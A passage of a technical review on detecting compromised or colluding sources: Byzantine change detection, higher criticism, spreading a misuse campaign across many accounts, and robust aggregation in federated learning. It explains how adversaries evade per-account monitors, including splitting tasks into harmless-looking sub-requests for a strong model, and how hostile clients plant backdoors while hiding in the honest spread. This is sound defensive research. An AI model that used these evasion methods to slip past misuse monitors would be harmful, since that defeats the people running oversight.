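The simultaneous vote benefits much more. Even if all M compromised sensors vote for an alarm, L − M honest totals must be high at the same moment, and the chance of that shrinks like e^(−(L − M)h). The operator can therefore lower the threshold to about (ln γ)/(L − M), which shortens the delay by the same factor. The best choice is L = B, but the operator rarely knows B. The safe choice is then L = M + 1, which gives up the advantage over the L-th alarm.

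The low sum avoids this problem. With L = K − M, it discards the M largest totals and adds the rest, much like a trimmed mean that trims only the top. If the compromised sensors report high values to cause a false alarm, it discards their totals. If they report nothing, it discards M honest totals, and B − M sensors that register the change still contribute. The delay is about (ln γ)/((B − M)I), the same as for a vote with L = B, but the operator doesn't need to know B.

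The following table gives the approximate delays for 21 accounts scored daily, of which up to three are compromised, with a mean time to a false alarm of 31,600 days.

| Rule | Approximate delay | Days if all 18 honest accounts change | Days if 8 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth alarm | (ln γ)/I | 21 | 21 |
| Fourth alarm from seven groups of three | (2M + 1)(ln γ)/(K I) | 7 | Depends on the grouping |
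| Vote of 4 | (ln γ)/I | 21 | 21 |
| Vote of B | (ln γ)/((B − M)I) | 1.4 | 4 |
| Low sum of 18 | (ln γ)/((B − M)I) | 1.4 | 4 |

These formulas are accurate only when false alarms are extremely rare, so the shortest delays are rough guides at best.

The ranking reverses when honest sensors outnumber compromised ones by exactly one. The only permitted value of L is then M + 1 for all three rules. Fellouris and colleagues prove that the L-th alarm is better than the vote, and the vote better than the low sum, at every false-alarm rate. When the compromised sensors push for an alarm, a single mistaken alarm from an honest sensor triggers both the L-th alarm and the vote. When the compromised sensors stay silent, both rules need every honest sensor to raise an alarm, but the L-th alarm doesn't need them to do so at the same time. The low sum is as slow as the vote at the same threshold, and it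 gives false alarms sooner because several moderate totals from honest sensors can add up to the threshold.

Their simulations used the same two bell curves as the running example, with every honest sensor seeing the change. With two compromised sensors and three honest ones, the third alarm was fastest, followed by the vote and then the low sum. With one compromised sensor and five honest ones, the low sum was fastest, followed by the vote of five, the second alarm applied to groups, and the ordinary second alarm. For this second case, the formulas predict that the grouped version takes half as long as the ordinary second alarm, and that the vote and the low sum each take a quarter as long. Since the last two predictions are equal, the low sum's advantage over the vote in the simulations comes from smaller terms that the formulas leave out.

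### Each liar cancels one honest sensor

Fellouris and colleagues conjectured that no rule could improve on a delay of (ln γ)/((B − M)I). Huang, Huang and Lin (2019) proved this in *Asymptotic Optimality in Byzantine Distributed Quickest Change Detection*. They imagined compromised sensors that send abnormal-looking data before the change and normal-looking data after it, the reverse of honest sensors. They then made the fusion centre's task easier by giving it the identities of all but M of the honest sensors.

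That leaves 2M unidentified sensors, half honest and half compromised. Before the change, M of them look normal and M look abnormal. After it, the two halves swap roles, so there are still M of each. The fusion centre cannot distinguish the halves, so only the identified honest sensors provide evidence of a change. Even a rule given their identities cannot achieve a shorter delay than the conjectured one, so no rule without that information can. The compromised sensors don't need to coordinate or observe the other sensors.

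The proof also shows that one bit per sensor is enough to reach the optimal delay when false alarms are very rare, because the vote of B reaches that delay. In practice a smaller vote may be faster, since a vote of B must wait for the slowest sensor. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work on systems with no compromised sensors, which suggests waiting for only a majority.

With many sources, the formulas can also be far too optimistic, because they treat the number of sources as fixed while γ grows without limit. *Bandwidth-Constrained Distributed Quickest Change Detection in Heterogeneous Sensor Networks* (2022) gives a more careful bound for a simultaneous vote among honest sensors. With equal thresholds, the probability that L of K sensors cause a false alarm within z steps is at most z × C(K, L) × e^(−Lh). For a vote of ten among 1,000 accounts, C(K, L) is about 2.6 × 10²³. The simple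 formula gives a threshold of about 1 and a delay of two days. Using the bound to guarantee the false-alarm target requires a threshold of about 6.5, which raises the delay to about 13 days.

One way to reduce the number of combinations is to count votes only from a chosen subset of sensors. *Syndrome-based Fusion Rules in Heterogeneous Distributed Quickest Change Detection* (2024) describes this option for sensors of unequal quality. However, the system will miss any event that only the excluded sensors detect.

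### Sources that are bad only some of the time

A Byzantine sensor may send false readings every day, but many faults are occasional and can affect any source. Zhang, Mei and Shi adapted the breakdown point to occasional faults in *Robust Change Detection for Large-Scale Data Streams*. Their false-alarm breakdown point is roughly the smallest share of outliers that makes a monitor's designed time to a false alarm unreliable. For the two bell curves, ordinary CUSUM has a breakdown point of zero, because even very rare outliers can make the average contribution positive if they are large enough. Clipping at 1.58 raises the breakdown point to about 22 percent, the limit calculated earlier. Zhang and colleagues use a different bounded measure of evidence, which doesn't require the designer to know how common outliers are.

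They combine the sources by adding up the largest totals, whereas the low sum adds up the smallest. This makes sense if a change affects only a few of many sources and outliers are brief, because the few affected totals stand out. It is dangerous if a source can keep reporting false data. Fellouris and colleagues rejected sums of the largest totals because an adversary could raise false alarms without help from any honest sensor. A designer therefore has to decide which is more likely, a real event that affects only a few sources or a few sources that keep reporting false data.

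Occasional contamination also limits what a monitor can detect in a single stream. Tang and colleagues studied a stream in which a share ε of observations is contaminated and may follow any distribution. If normal data have tails like a bell curve's, no method can reliably detect a shift in the mean smaller than about ε√ln(1/ε), up to a constant factor, because contamination can imitate it. Larger shifts can be detected faster, but however large the shift, the monitor still needs about ln(Δ/α)/ln(1/ε) observations, again up to a constant factor, where Δ is the number of observations before the change and α is the permitted probability of a false alarm.

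That minimum works like a quorum applied to successive observations. Contamination could explain one enormous score, or two in a row, but each additional one multiplies the probability of that explanation by ε, the contamination rate. With 1 percent contamination, a change after 1,000 observations and a permitted false-alarm probability of one in 1,000, the formula gives a minimum of three observations.

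## What happens when the same evidence is spread over more sources

An adversary with many accounts can choose how to divide the work among them. Suppose a misuse campaign adds a total of 200 to the scores of the thousand accounts. The adversary could concentrate this total on 4 accounts, which would score 50 each on average, or spread it over 20 accounts at 10 each, 100 at 2 each, or 400 at 0.5 each.

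The table compares three alarms. One fires if any account scores above 5.4. Another, the quorum alarm, fires if at least 8 accounts score above 3. The third limits each score to between -3 and 3 and fires if the sum exceeds 126.5. On harmless data, the quorum alarm fires about once in 12,000 days, and each of the others fires roughly once in 30,000 days.

| Accounts used | Average rise per account | Largest score above 5.4: alarms per 100 days | Eight accounts above 3: alarms per 100 days | Capped sum above 126.5: alarms per 100 days |
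|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 100 | 5 | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | More than 99 | 98 |
| 400 | 0.5 | Fewer than 1 | 2 | 99 |

The capped sum misses the 4 accounts because the cap reduces their total from 200 to 12. It usually misses the 20 accounts because the cap leaves only 60 of the 200. The cap removes about 8 of the 200 with 100 accounts, and less than 1 with 400 accounts.

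A cap on each source has little effect on a widely spread attack, because almost none of the attack's score is above the cap. A sum without a cap would catch the 400 accounts on 99 days in 100, just as the capped sum does. The coalitions hidden by caps are small and strong, since most of their score is removed. A floor, meaning a level below which a score is ignored, hides large, weak coalitions. The quorum has a floor at 3 and the largest-score rule has one at 5.4. A quorum also hides very small coalitions of any strength, because 4 accounts cannot cast the 8 votes it needs.

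### Formulas for any coalition

Suppose a total increase of S is split equally among m of the n accounts, so that each rises by S/m, and let Q(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z.

- A largest-score rule with threshold t misses the coalition with probability of about (1 − Q(t − S/m))ᵐ.
- A quorum with its bar at b sees m × Q(b − S/m) + (n − m) × Q(b) accounts above the bar on average, and fires on about half of all days when this is close to the required number.
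- A sum capped at c has an average of about min(mc, S), which it must lift above its threshold.

With S = 200, the largest-score rule fires on at least half of all days against coalitions of up to about 64 accounts. The quorum does so against coalitions of 7 to nearly 160, and the capped sum against coalitions of 43 or more.

The formulas also show how much evidence a coalition of fixed size can hide. With 400 accounts, an adversary can reach a total of about 127 before the capped sum fires on half of all days. The limit is about 350 for the quorum and about 990 for the largest score. With 40 accounts, the capped sum fires on at most about 42% of days, however much evidence they produce.

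The capped sum needs an accurate baseline to detect misuse by 400 accounts, because that misuse raises the average score across the service by only 0.2. If every harmless score rose by 0.1, the capped sum would raise a false alarm about one day in five. The quorum would raise one about once in four years, and the largest-score rule about once in 47 years.

### Rare and weak signals

Statisticians have worked out how much evidence any rule needs, using a model in which a small, unknown set of sources has a slightly raised mean. Of the n sources, n^(1 − β) are affected, so a larger β means fewer of them, and μ is the increase in each one's mean. Scores from the other sources follow the standard normal distribution.

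The answer changes at β = ½, where √n sources are affected (about 32 of the thousand accounts). In the dense regime, where more than √n sources are affected, *Large-scale inference with block structure* (Kou and Walther, 2019) gives the condition for reliable detection as μ = nʳ with r > β − ½. This means the total rise must be large compared with √n, which is also the standard deviation of a plain sum.

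In the sparse regime, with fewer than √n affected sources, a rise too small to move the total can still be detectable. It is usual to write it as μ = √(2r ln n). The detection boundary is then

ρ*(β) = β − ½ for ½ < β ≤ ¾, and (1 − √(1 − β))² for ¾ < β < 1.

If r is above ρ*(β), the best test's false-alarm and miss probabilities both approach zero as n grows. If r is below it, their sum approaches 1 for every test, which is no better than guessing. The next table applies these formulas to the thousand accounts.

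| Accounts used | β | Rise per account at the boundary | Total rise at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.05 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 19 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 400 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 32 |

These figures are rough because the theory describes very large n, and a thousand accounts is not very large. A service that tolerates one false alarm in 86 years also needs much stronger evidence. Still, the campaign with a total of 200 is far above the boundary in all four cases, so each miss in the first table is due to the choice of rule, not a lack of evidence. The last column suggests that an adversary gains by spreading out until the coalition reaches about √n accounts, and gains little after that.

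*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) compares two common tests in a model where effects can go in either direction. One adds up the squares of all the scores and the other uses only the largest score. The sum of squares is essentially optimal up to β = ½, and the largest score is optimal from β = ¾, which for a thousand accounts means five or fewer affected accounts. Neither is optimal between those values. To detect a single affected source among a million, the sum of squares requires a rise in that source's score of the order of n^¼, about 32, while the largest score requires only about √(2 ln n), or 5.3.

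*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies the intermediate range. The detection boundary for a test that uses only the largest score is (1 − √(1 − β))² throughout the sparse regime. If the evidence is spread over 20 of the thousand accounts, each of their scores must rise by 1.27 to reach that boundary, compared with 0.96 for the best test.

Donoho and Jin also found that, for weak signals, the most informative score level is 2μ, twice the most common misuse score. Fewer misuse scores get that high, but harmless scores become rare so quickly that misuse scores stand out more there. This rule holds until 2μ reaches √(2 ln n), about 3.7 for a thousand accounts. Beyond that, harmless scores are so rare that looking higher gains nothing. A quorum's bar should therefore be above the typical misuse score, though with only a thousand accounts the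 best bar is lower than the theory suggests. If the scores of 100 accounts rise by 1.5 each, the excess over chance, measured in standard deviations, is greatest with a bar of about 2.3 rather than 3.

Knowing how the affected sources are arranged makes detection easier. Kou and Walther showed that if the sources have a known order and the affected ones are consecutive, a test that scans intervals can find a rise as small as √(2β ln n) divided by the square root of the number of affected sources. If the 20 accounts had opened one after another, the smallest detectable rise per account would drop from 0.96 to about 0.63.

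The defender also benefits when an adversary divides the work unevenly among sources. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) shows that in the sparse regime, if signal strengths vary randomly around a common scale from source to source, the detection boundary depends on the largest strength their distribution allows. An adversary with a fixed total signal strength therefore does best to divide it evenly.

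Even in the dense regime, adding up scores is not always best when the scores don't follow bell curves. *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) studies a watermark that uses a secret key to influence a model's choice of each token (a word or part of one). Someone with the key can score each token and add up the scores, so the tokens act as the sources. In a test with 400-token texts, the usual sum detected 87.8 percent of watermarked texts. Replacing 5 percent of the tokens with synonyms lowered this to 64.7 percent, and replacing the 5 percent that carried the strongest signals lowered it to 30.2 percent.

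In Li and colleagues' theory, a share n^(−p) of the n tokens still carries the watermark, and the model gives a combined probability of about n^(−q) to tokens other than its favourite. Any sum of fixed scores works only if q + p is below ½, while the best test works if q + 2p is below 1. For example, with 400 tokens and q = 0.4, the alternatives have a probability of about 9 percent. Ignoring constant factors, detection then requires roughly 55 percent of the tokens to keep their watermark with a sum, and roughly 17 percent with the best test. Li and colleagues reached the better boundary with a test that compares the whole distribution of scores with the one expected from human text, and ignores the most extreme scores for stability.

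### Higher criticism

A service rarely knows how many accounts an adversary will use, so it can't choose the right threshold for a quorum in advance. Higher criticism tries many thresholds and keeps the most suspicious result. The name comes from the statistician John Tukey, who told of a young researcher delighted to find 11 of 250 tests significant at the 5 percent level. A senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

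Tukey proposed measuring the difference between the observed and expected shares in standard deviations, which gives about −0.4 in this case. Donoho and Jin extended this to all significance levels up to some limit, often one half. The calculation starts with a p-value for each source, the probability that a harmless source would score at least as high. After sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, it takes

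HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)),

where p₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest. Suppose ten accounts score 2.1, 1.9, 1.8, 1.6, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, −0.3, −0.7 and −1.2. The first half of the list gives the following values.

| Rank i | Score | p-value | Share of accounts, i/n | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.029 | 0.2 | 3.22 |
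| 3 | 1.8 | 0.036 | 0.3 | 4.48 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.055 | 0.4 | 4.79 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.212 | 0.5 | 2.23 |

The fourth account gives √10 × (0.4 − 0.055) / √(0.055 × 0.945) = 4.79, which is the largest value and therefore the higher criticism score. The top account's score of 2.1 is unremarkable by itself, because the highest of ten harmless accounts reaches that level about one time in six. But four accounts have p-values of 0.055 or less, when chance would produce about half of one on average. Investigators can also use the position of the maximum to list suspects, in this case the first four accounts.

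As the number of sources grows, higher criticism detects any signal above the detection boundary, even if nobody specifies how many sources are affected or how strongly. Donoho and Jin simulated a million sources, of which 1,000 rose by 2.04. The total rise of 2,040 is only about two standard deviations of the sum, and the individual rises are far below the highest harmless scores. In a similar simulation in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, Donoho and Jin (2015) found that the higher criticism scores with and without the signal were well separated.

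Close to the boundary, however, the predicted success can require an impractically large number of sources. In one of the 2004 examples, with √n sources affected and r = 0.05, the average excess at the most informative level is 1.64 standard deviations for a million sources and 2.29 for ten billion. The approximate threshold for ten billion sources is 2.50, so the signal usually stays below it even then.

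A single account can also dominate the original statistic. Among 1,000 accounts, one score of 4.75 has a p-value of about one in a million, which produces a higher criticism score of about 31.6. Such scores sometimes occur by chance, so the threshold has to be high. In the 2015 simulations, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 required a threshold of 30.27. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend a version called HC⁺, which skips every term whose p-value is 1/n or less. Its threshold for the same false-alarm rate is 5.03.

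HC⁺ works much like a cap. A very high score adds one to the count of suspicious accounts and can raise the result by no more than about 1. The four accounts that score 50 each therefore add at most about 4, so HC⁺ usually misses them at a threshold of 5.03. The same is true of any rule that four liars cannot trigger. HC⁺ is also worse than a sum at detecting the 400 accounts. Their average excess is at most about 5.3 standard deviations at any one bar, compared with 6.3 for the sum, and trying many bars requires a higher threshold.

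### Filtering many streams over time

Liu, Zhang and Mei (2015), in *Scalable SUM-Shrinkage Schemes for Distributed Monitoring Large-Scale Data Streams*, looked for a similar compromise in continuous monitoring. Each sensor keeps a CUSUM total, and a central monitor filters the totals before adding them up. They considered three filters:

- Hard thresholding keeps a total unchanged if it is at least b and otherwise counts it as zero.
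- Soft thresholding subtracts b from each total and counts negative results as zero.
- Top-r thresholding keeps only the r largest totals.

For example, if five sensors have totals of 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0.5, their plain sum is 15.5. Hard thresholding at 2 gives 14, soft thresholding at 2 gives 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, and top-2 thresholding gives 11.

Liu and colleagues simulated 100 sensors whose readings followed a standard bell curve until a change raised the mean of some of them to 1. They set each rule's threshold so that the mean time to a false alarm was about 5,000 observations, and measured the average delay before the rule detected the change.

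| Rule | 1 sensor affected | 3 affected | 10 affected | 20 affected | 100 affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 23.3 | 16.3 | 12.4 | 10.9 | 8.7 |
| Sum of all totals | 52.1 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Top-10 thresholding | 34.1 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Hard thresholding, b = 4.6 | 39.8 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Soft thresholding, b = 2.3 | 33.9 | 15.4 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Soft thresholding, b = 4.6 | 25.2 | 13.8 | 8.4 | 6.7 | 4.4 |

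The largest total was fastest at detecting a change only when a single sensor changed. Soft thresholding with b = 4.6 was almost as fast in that case and detected a change in all 100 sensors in half the time. With b = 2.3, it matched top-10 thresholding when ten sensors changed, even though the latter was designed for that number. Soft thresholding therefore looks like the better choice for a service that doesn't know the size of the coalition.

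Filtering also reduces communication, because sensors with low totals don't have to report. When nothing is wrong, at most about 10 percent of the sensors report at any time with b = 2.3, and at most about 1 percent with b = 4.6.

The floors in these filters only delay detection if the change is large enough, because an affected sensor's total keeps rising until it passes the floor. If the change is too small, the CUSUM itself acts as a floor. For example, a CUSUM designed for a rise of 1 adds the score minus 0.5 each day, so the 400 accounts that rise by 0.5 would add nothing on average. Their totals would creep upwards only through random fluctuations, and would level off if the rise were smaller.

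None of the three filters limits a large total, so a designer who wants to limit any single source's influence needs to add a cap, such as a fixed maximum on what each sensor contributes after soft thresholding.

Higher criticism can also combine CUSUM totals once they are converted to p-values. Gong, Kipnis and Xie (2024), in *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection*, tested this with 10,000 streams and a mean time to a false alarm of 5,000 observations. When ten streams changed, higher criticism took an average of 12.4 observations to detect the change, and the smallest p-value took 12.7. A sum of the logarithms of all the p-values took 998, close to the simulation's limit of 1,000. When 1,000 streams changed, the three methods took 3.5, 4.2 and 7.2 observations respectively, but a rule that adds up likelihood ratios, each of which allows for a small chance that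 the stream has changed, needed only one. Higher criticism was therefore a good choice for small coalitions and a safe but slower choice for large ones.

After an alarm, the service has to decide which accounts to investigate. Li (2017), in *A Two-stage Online Monitoring Procedure for High-Dimensional Data Streams*, recommends a separate threshold for this step, so the service can tolerate more false accusations without raising more false alarms. In one simulation, 10 of 100 streams changed and the mean time to a false alarm was 200 observations. A single-stage method took an average of 48.0 observations to identify all ten. The two-stage method took 33.2 when the operator accepted an average of up to five wrongly flagged streams at each step. When only one stream changed, the two-stage method was slightly slower, taking 54.0 observations compared with 50.4.

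### When splitting reduces the total

All the calculations for the campaign assume that splitting a task leaves its total evidence at 200. This is reasonable if each step is suspicious by itself. If a campaign needs 100 requests and each adds 2 to the score of the account that sends it, moving requests between accounts doesn't change the total. Log-likelihood ratios of independent observations add in the same way.

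The assumption fails when the suspicion comes from seeing the steps together. Suppose a task would add 200 to the score of one account that did all of it, but adds only 0.1 to each of 400 accounts when split among them. The total is then 40, and the capped sum fires on about 3 days in 1,000. If the fragments look exactly like ordinary requests, each has a log-likelihood ratio of zero, so the total is zero however many there are. No cap, quorum or higher criticism statistic can recover evidence missing from the individual scores.

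*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes an attacker who exploits this by sending harmless-looking sub-tasks to a strong model and using a weaker one to assemble the answers. To detect such an attacker, a monitor has to examine related requests together before scoring them. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this across accounts.

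## Clipping and robust averaging in federated learning

Much of the practical work on limiting single sources comes from federated learning, where a hostile client can send the server anything it likes.

*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) divides each round of training into three steps. A server sends the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, to a random selection of clients. Each client adjusts the parameters to fit its own data and returns the result. The server then averages the results into a new model. The standard method gives more weight to clients with more data, but a server can rarely verify how much data a client has, so many systems weight all clients equally. In effect, each client sends an update, which is the list of changes it made to the parameters. An update has a direction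 and a length, or norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If nothing limits the norm, one client can move the average anywhere.

### Four ways to limit a client

Norm clipping shortens any update longer than a cap λ and keeps its direction:

clip(x) = x × min(1, λ/‖x‖)

Suppose 5 of 100 clients collude and the cap is 1. Each client can add at most 1/100 to the average, so the five together can move it by at most 0.05 in a round.

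Over 100 rounds the shifts could add up to 5 if honest clients' updates did not counteract them. Usually they do, because once the model moves away from what suits the honest clients' data, their updates point back towards it. If honest updates undo a fraction h of the displacement each round, the displacement levels off at 0.05/(0.95h), which is about 0.5 if h is one tenth but about 53 if h is one thousandth. Colluding clients therefore have the most effect where honest updates correct the model least, for instance on kinds of input that few honest clients have in their data.

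Clipping around zero is wasteful when honest updates have a lot in common. Suppose that honest clients all report values near 10 for some parameter, with none outside 9 to 11. A cap that leaves them unchanged must be at least 11, and five attackers reporting −11 then pull the average from 10 to 8.95. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proposed centred clipping, which limits each update's distance from a reference point v:

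new v = v + (1/n) × Σ (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

With v at 10 and a radius τ of 1, the same five attackers move the average by only 0.05.

The method depends on a good centre. Karimireddy and colleagues use the previous round's average as the centre and apply the formula once. If the centre is far off, the formula clips honest updates too, and the server may have to apply it several times. According to their theorem, when 5 percent of clients are hostile, each repetition roughly halves the amount a bad starting centre adds to the bound on the squared error. The theorem covers at most 10 percent hostile clients. Its error bound has a constant of 4,000, so it is a guide to how the error scales but not to how large it is.

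The clipping radius also needs protection. In *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Raynal and Troncoso (2024) tested a version of clipping in which each participant clips around its own update and sets the radius from the spread of its neighbours' updates. Attackers who exaggerated that spread nearly tripled the radius, which made a subsequent attack about three times as fast.

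The coordinate-wise trimmed mean doesn't need a centre. It trims each parameter separately, so a client can lose its influence on one parameter and keep it on another.

Krum scores each update as a whole. If the server expects f hostile clients among n, an update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the n − f nearest updates (counting itself), and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. MultiKrum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, often n − f of them. Practitioners prefer MultiKrum, but it had no proof of robustness until *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) supplied one. The paper divides the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates by the variance of those updates, and measures robustness by the largest value this ratio can take. For every rule, that value is at least f/(n − 2f).

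The table applies their formulas to 100 clients, 5 of them hostile. It gives the square root of the ratio, so the errors are in standard deviations of the honest updates.

| Rule | Worst-case error is at least | Worst-case error is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Any rule | 0.24 | Depends on the rule |
| MultiKrum, averaging 95 updates | 0.47 | 1.39 |
| Krum | 1.03 | 2.48 |

The ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, so these bounds don't show which is better here. In experiments that Bareilles and colleagues cite, MultiKrum was more robust than Krum and trained faster.

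Krum does badly when clients fall into two groups, because it has to pick one client. If 49 clients report 1 and 51 report 0, it returns 0, although the average is 0.49. MultiKrum can keep attackers while dropping honest clients. Suppose that 5 honest clients report −1, 90 report 0 and 5 attackers report 0.99. MultiKrum drops the five updates furthest from the rest, which are the honest ones at −1, because the attackers' updates are slightly closer to the majority's.

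### Hiding in the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (2019) described a general attack in which malicious clients make small changes to many parameters. These changes can disrupt training or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by particular inputs. The attack got past every defence of its time.

An example with one parameter shows why. Suppose the values from 95 honest clients follow a standard normal distribution and five attackers all report the same value. The table shows how far the attackers move the result on average.

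| Rule | All five report 1.5 | All five report 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.075 | 5 |
| Average with values clipped at 2 in either direction | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| Average without the 5 highest and 5 lowest | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Median | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The three rules work very well when attackers report 100 but hardly at all when they report 1.5. About six honest clients report more than 1.5, so trimming usually removes honest clients and keeps the attackers. By reporting 1.5, the attackers give up at most about a quarter of the shift they could cause under these rules, and the server has no basis for singling them out.

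The honest average fluctuates by about 0.1 from one round to the next, so a shift of 0.08 can't be detected in a single round. But over 100 rounds, independent fluctuations add up to only about 1, while the shifts add up to about 8. The shift attackers can cause also grows in proportion to the spread of the honest values. If that spread were ten times as large, each attacker could report 15, and together they would move the average by about 0.8 a round.

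Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no method can fully prevent this if shuffling the clients' updates within each round leaves its result unchanged. That includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum in their usual forms. In the worst case, the remaining error is at least of the order δσ²/μ, where δ is the hostile share of clients, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how steeply the honest clients' error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. When μ is small, honest updates correct the model only weakly, so the accumulated shift can become very large.

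Their remedy is momentum. Instead of its latest gradient g (the slope of its error, which tells it how to adjust the parameters), each client reports a running average m of its gradients:

new m = (1 − β) × g + β × old m

Random variation partly cancels in this average, but a steady push in one direction doesn't. With β at 0.9, the standard deviation of an honest client's reports falls from 1 to about 0.23, so an attacker who keeps reporting 1.5 is more than six standard deviations from the mean. The attackers can avoid standing out by reporting about 0.34 instead, but their shift is then less than a quarter of what it was. In image classification tests with 25 clients, 5 of which used the 2019 attack, centred clipping with momentum nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

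Momentum works only if the same clients stay hostile from round to round. If a different group could turn hostile each round, the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, so that attackers cannot change identities or invent new ones.

### Honest clients who are always unusual

Momentum averages out random variation within a client, but it leaves lasting differences between clients. For example, a children's hospital will send unusual updates in every round of a project that trains mostly on adults. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves that such differences leave an error that no amount of training removes. For a given quality of averaging rule, the lower limit on this error is proportional to ζ√δ, where ζ measures how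 much the honest clients' average gradients differ and δ is the hostile share of clients. Doubling the differences therefore doubles the limit, as does quadrupling the hostile share. The paper also presents a method for non-convex problems, which are typical of neural networks, that comes within a constant factor of the limit.

Some aggregation rules discard updates from unusual clients even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 16 honest clients, each of which used one example at a time. Each digit was half as common as the one before. The median, Krum and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) reached only about 75 percent accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common digits. Models trained with these rules had learned only those two digits. Centred clipping and the trimmed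 mean were not limited in this way. Clipping has an advantage here because it shortens an unusual update but still includes it in the average.

Raynal and Troncoso argue that no choice of rule removes the conflict. A distance-based rule accepts an update if it lies close enough to some reference. To accept every good update and reject every bad one, a participant would have to know enough about what a good model looks like to build one alone. A rule that lets participants learn from others therefore also leaves room for manipulation. Testing each update on one's own data has the same problem, because a participant with enough data to judge updates reliably has little to learn from the others.

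Raynal and Troncoso varied the clipping radius in a group of 20 participants, two of them hostile. With a radius of 0.5, the honest participants learned almost nothing in 50 rounds, and the attackers made little progress. With a radius of 5, the honest participants learned quickly without an attack, but under attack the hostile pair gained almost complete control of the models. In another test, ten participants, two of them hostile, trained a model to predict diabetes. Under each of three robust rules, the final model predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. Its error rate was 32 percent, the same as the best result in the study that Raynal and Troncoso were reproducing, so the error rate alone would not have revealed the failure.

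This is a strong argument against any promise of complete protection, but the theorem concerns only perfect separation of good updates from bad ones. A cap can still be useful if it slows manipulation enough that training ends before the manipulation succeeds, or that honest updates undo most of it. The experiments also favored the attackers by letting them see the other participants' updates before sending their own, though Raynal and Troncoso cite evidence that estimates from earlier rounds work nearly as well.

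### Rounds with a hostile majority

A server that samples a few clients each round will sometimes draw mostly hostile ones. If 5 of 100 clients are hostile and the server samples five, hostile clients form a majority about once in 1,700 rounds. Training can take thousands of rounds, and without a cap on the size of each client's update, one such round is enough to ruin the model. Trimming and Krum don't help in that round, because the honest clients are the outliers.

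Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, dealt with this by clipping changes in gradients. The server keeps a running estimate of the overall gradient. In most rounds, the sampled clients report only how much their own gradients have changed since the last step, and the server clips each reported change to

λ = α × (distance the model moved in the last step)

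before combining the changes with a robust rule and adding the result to its estimate. If the problem is smooth, honest gradients can't change much when the model has barely moved, so a cap of this size discards little honest information. It also tightens as training settles down. Even if every sampled client is hostile, the damage is limited. Every so often, at random, the server asks a larger sample for complete gradients and replaces its estimate. That sample must be large enough to guarantee an honest majority.

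The most direct test used 15 honest and 5 hostile clients, and the server sampled four per round. The hostile clients behaved normally until they made up a majority of the sample, which happens in about one round in 31, and then pushed the model back towards its starting point. The model stayed near that point without clipping but converged to the exact solution with it. This was an easy case because every client had access to the same data. Malinovsky and colleagues also tested clipping on neural networks with clients whose data differed. Clipping did at least as well as no clipping, and no robust rule withstood the push-back attack without it, but they have no proof for this version. The original method also appears in Malinovskii's 2026 dissertation, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, which still lists "realistic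 Byzantine robustness" as future work.

### Adding privacy

For differential privacy, clients usually add random noise to their clipped updates, which makes robust averaging harder because it spreads out the honest updates. If honest updates have a standard deviation of 1 and each client adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, the combined standard deviation is about 3.2. Attackers who could hide 1.5 from the mean without the noise can then hide about 4.7 from it.

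*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) combines robust averaging, clipping, noise and two layers of momentum. It proves that the method works without the common assumption that gradients have a fixed maximum size, which fails even for simple problems. The error bound still contains a term that grows with both the share of hostile participants and the strength of the privacy guarantee. The experiments used only small networks and handwritten digits, so it is hard to say how much accuracy a large system would lose by using this combination.

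Encrypting updates so that the server can't read them makes them harder to compare. Zhang and colleagues report that one filter that compares encrypted updates needed about four hours of server time for a single round with 32 clients. They made the comparison take much less computation by first projecting each update down to far fewer numbers. The projection introduces errors that may let a malicious update through, so they clip the updates that pass the filter.

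### Poisoning an anomaly detector

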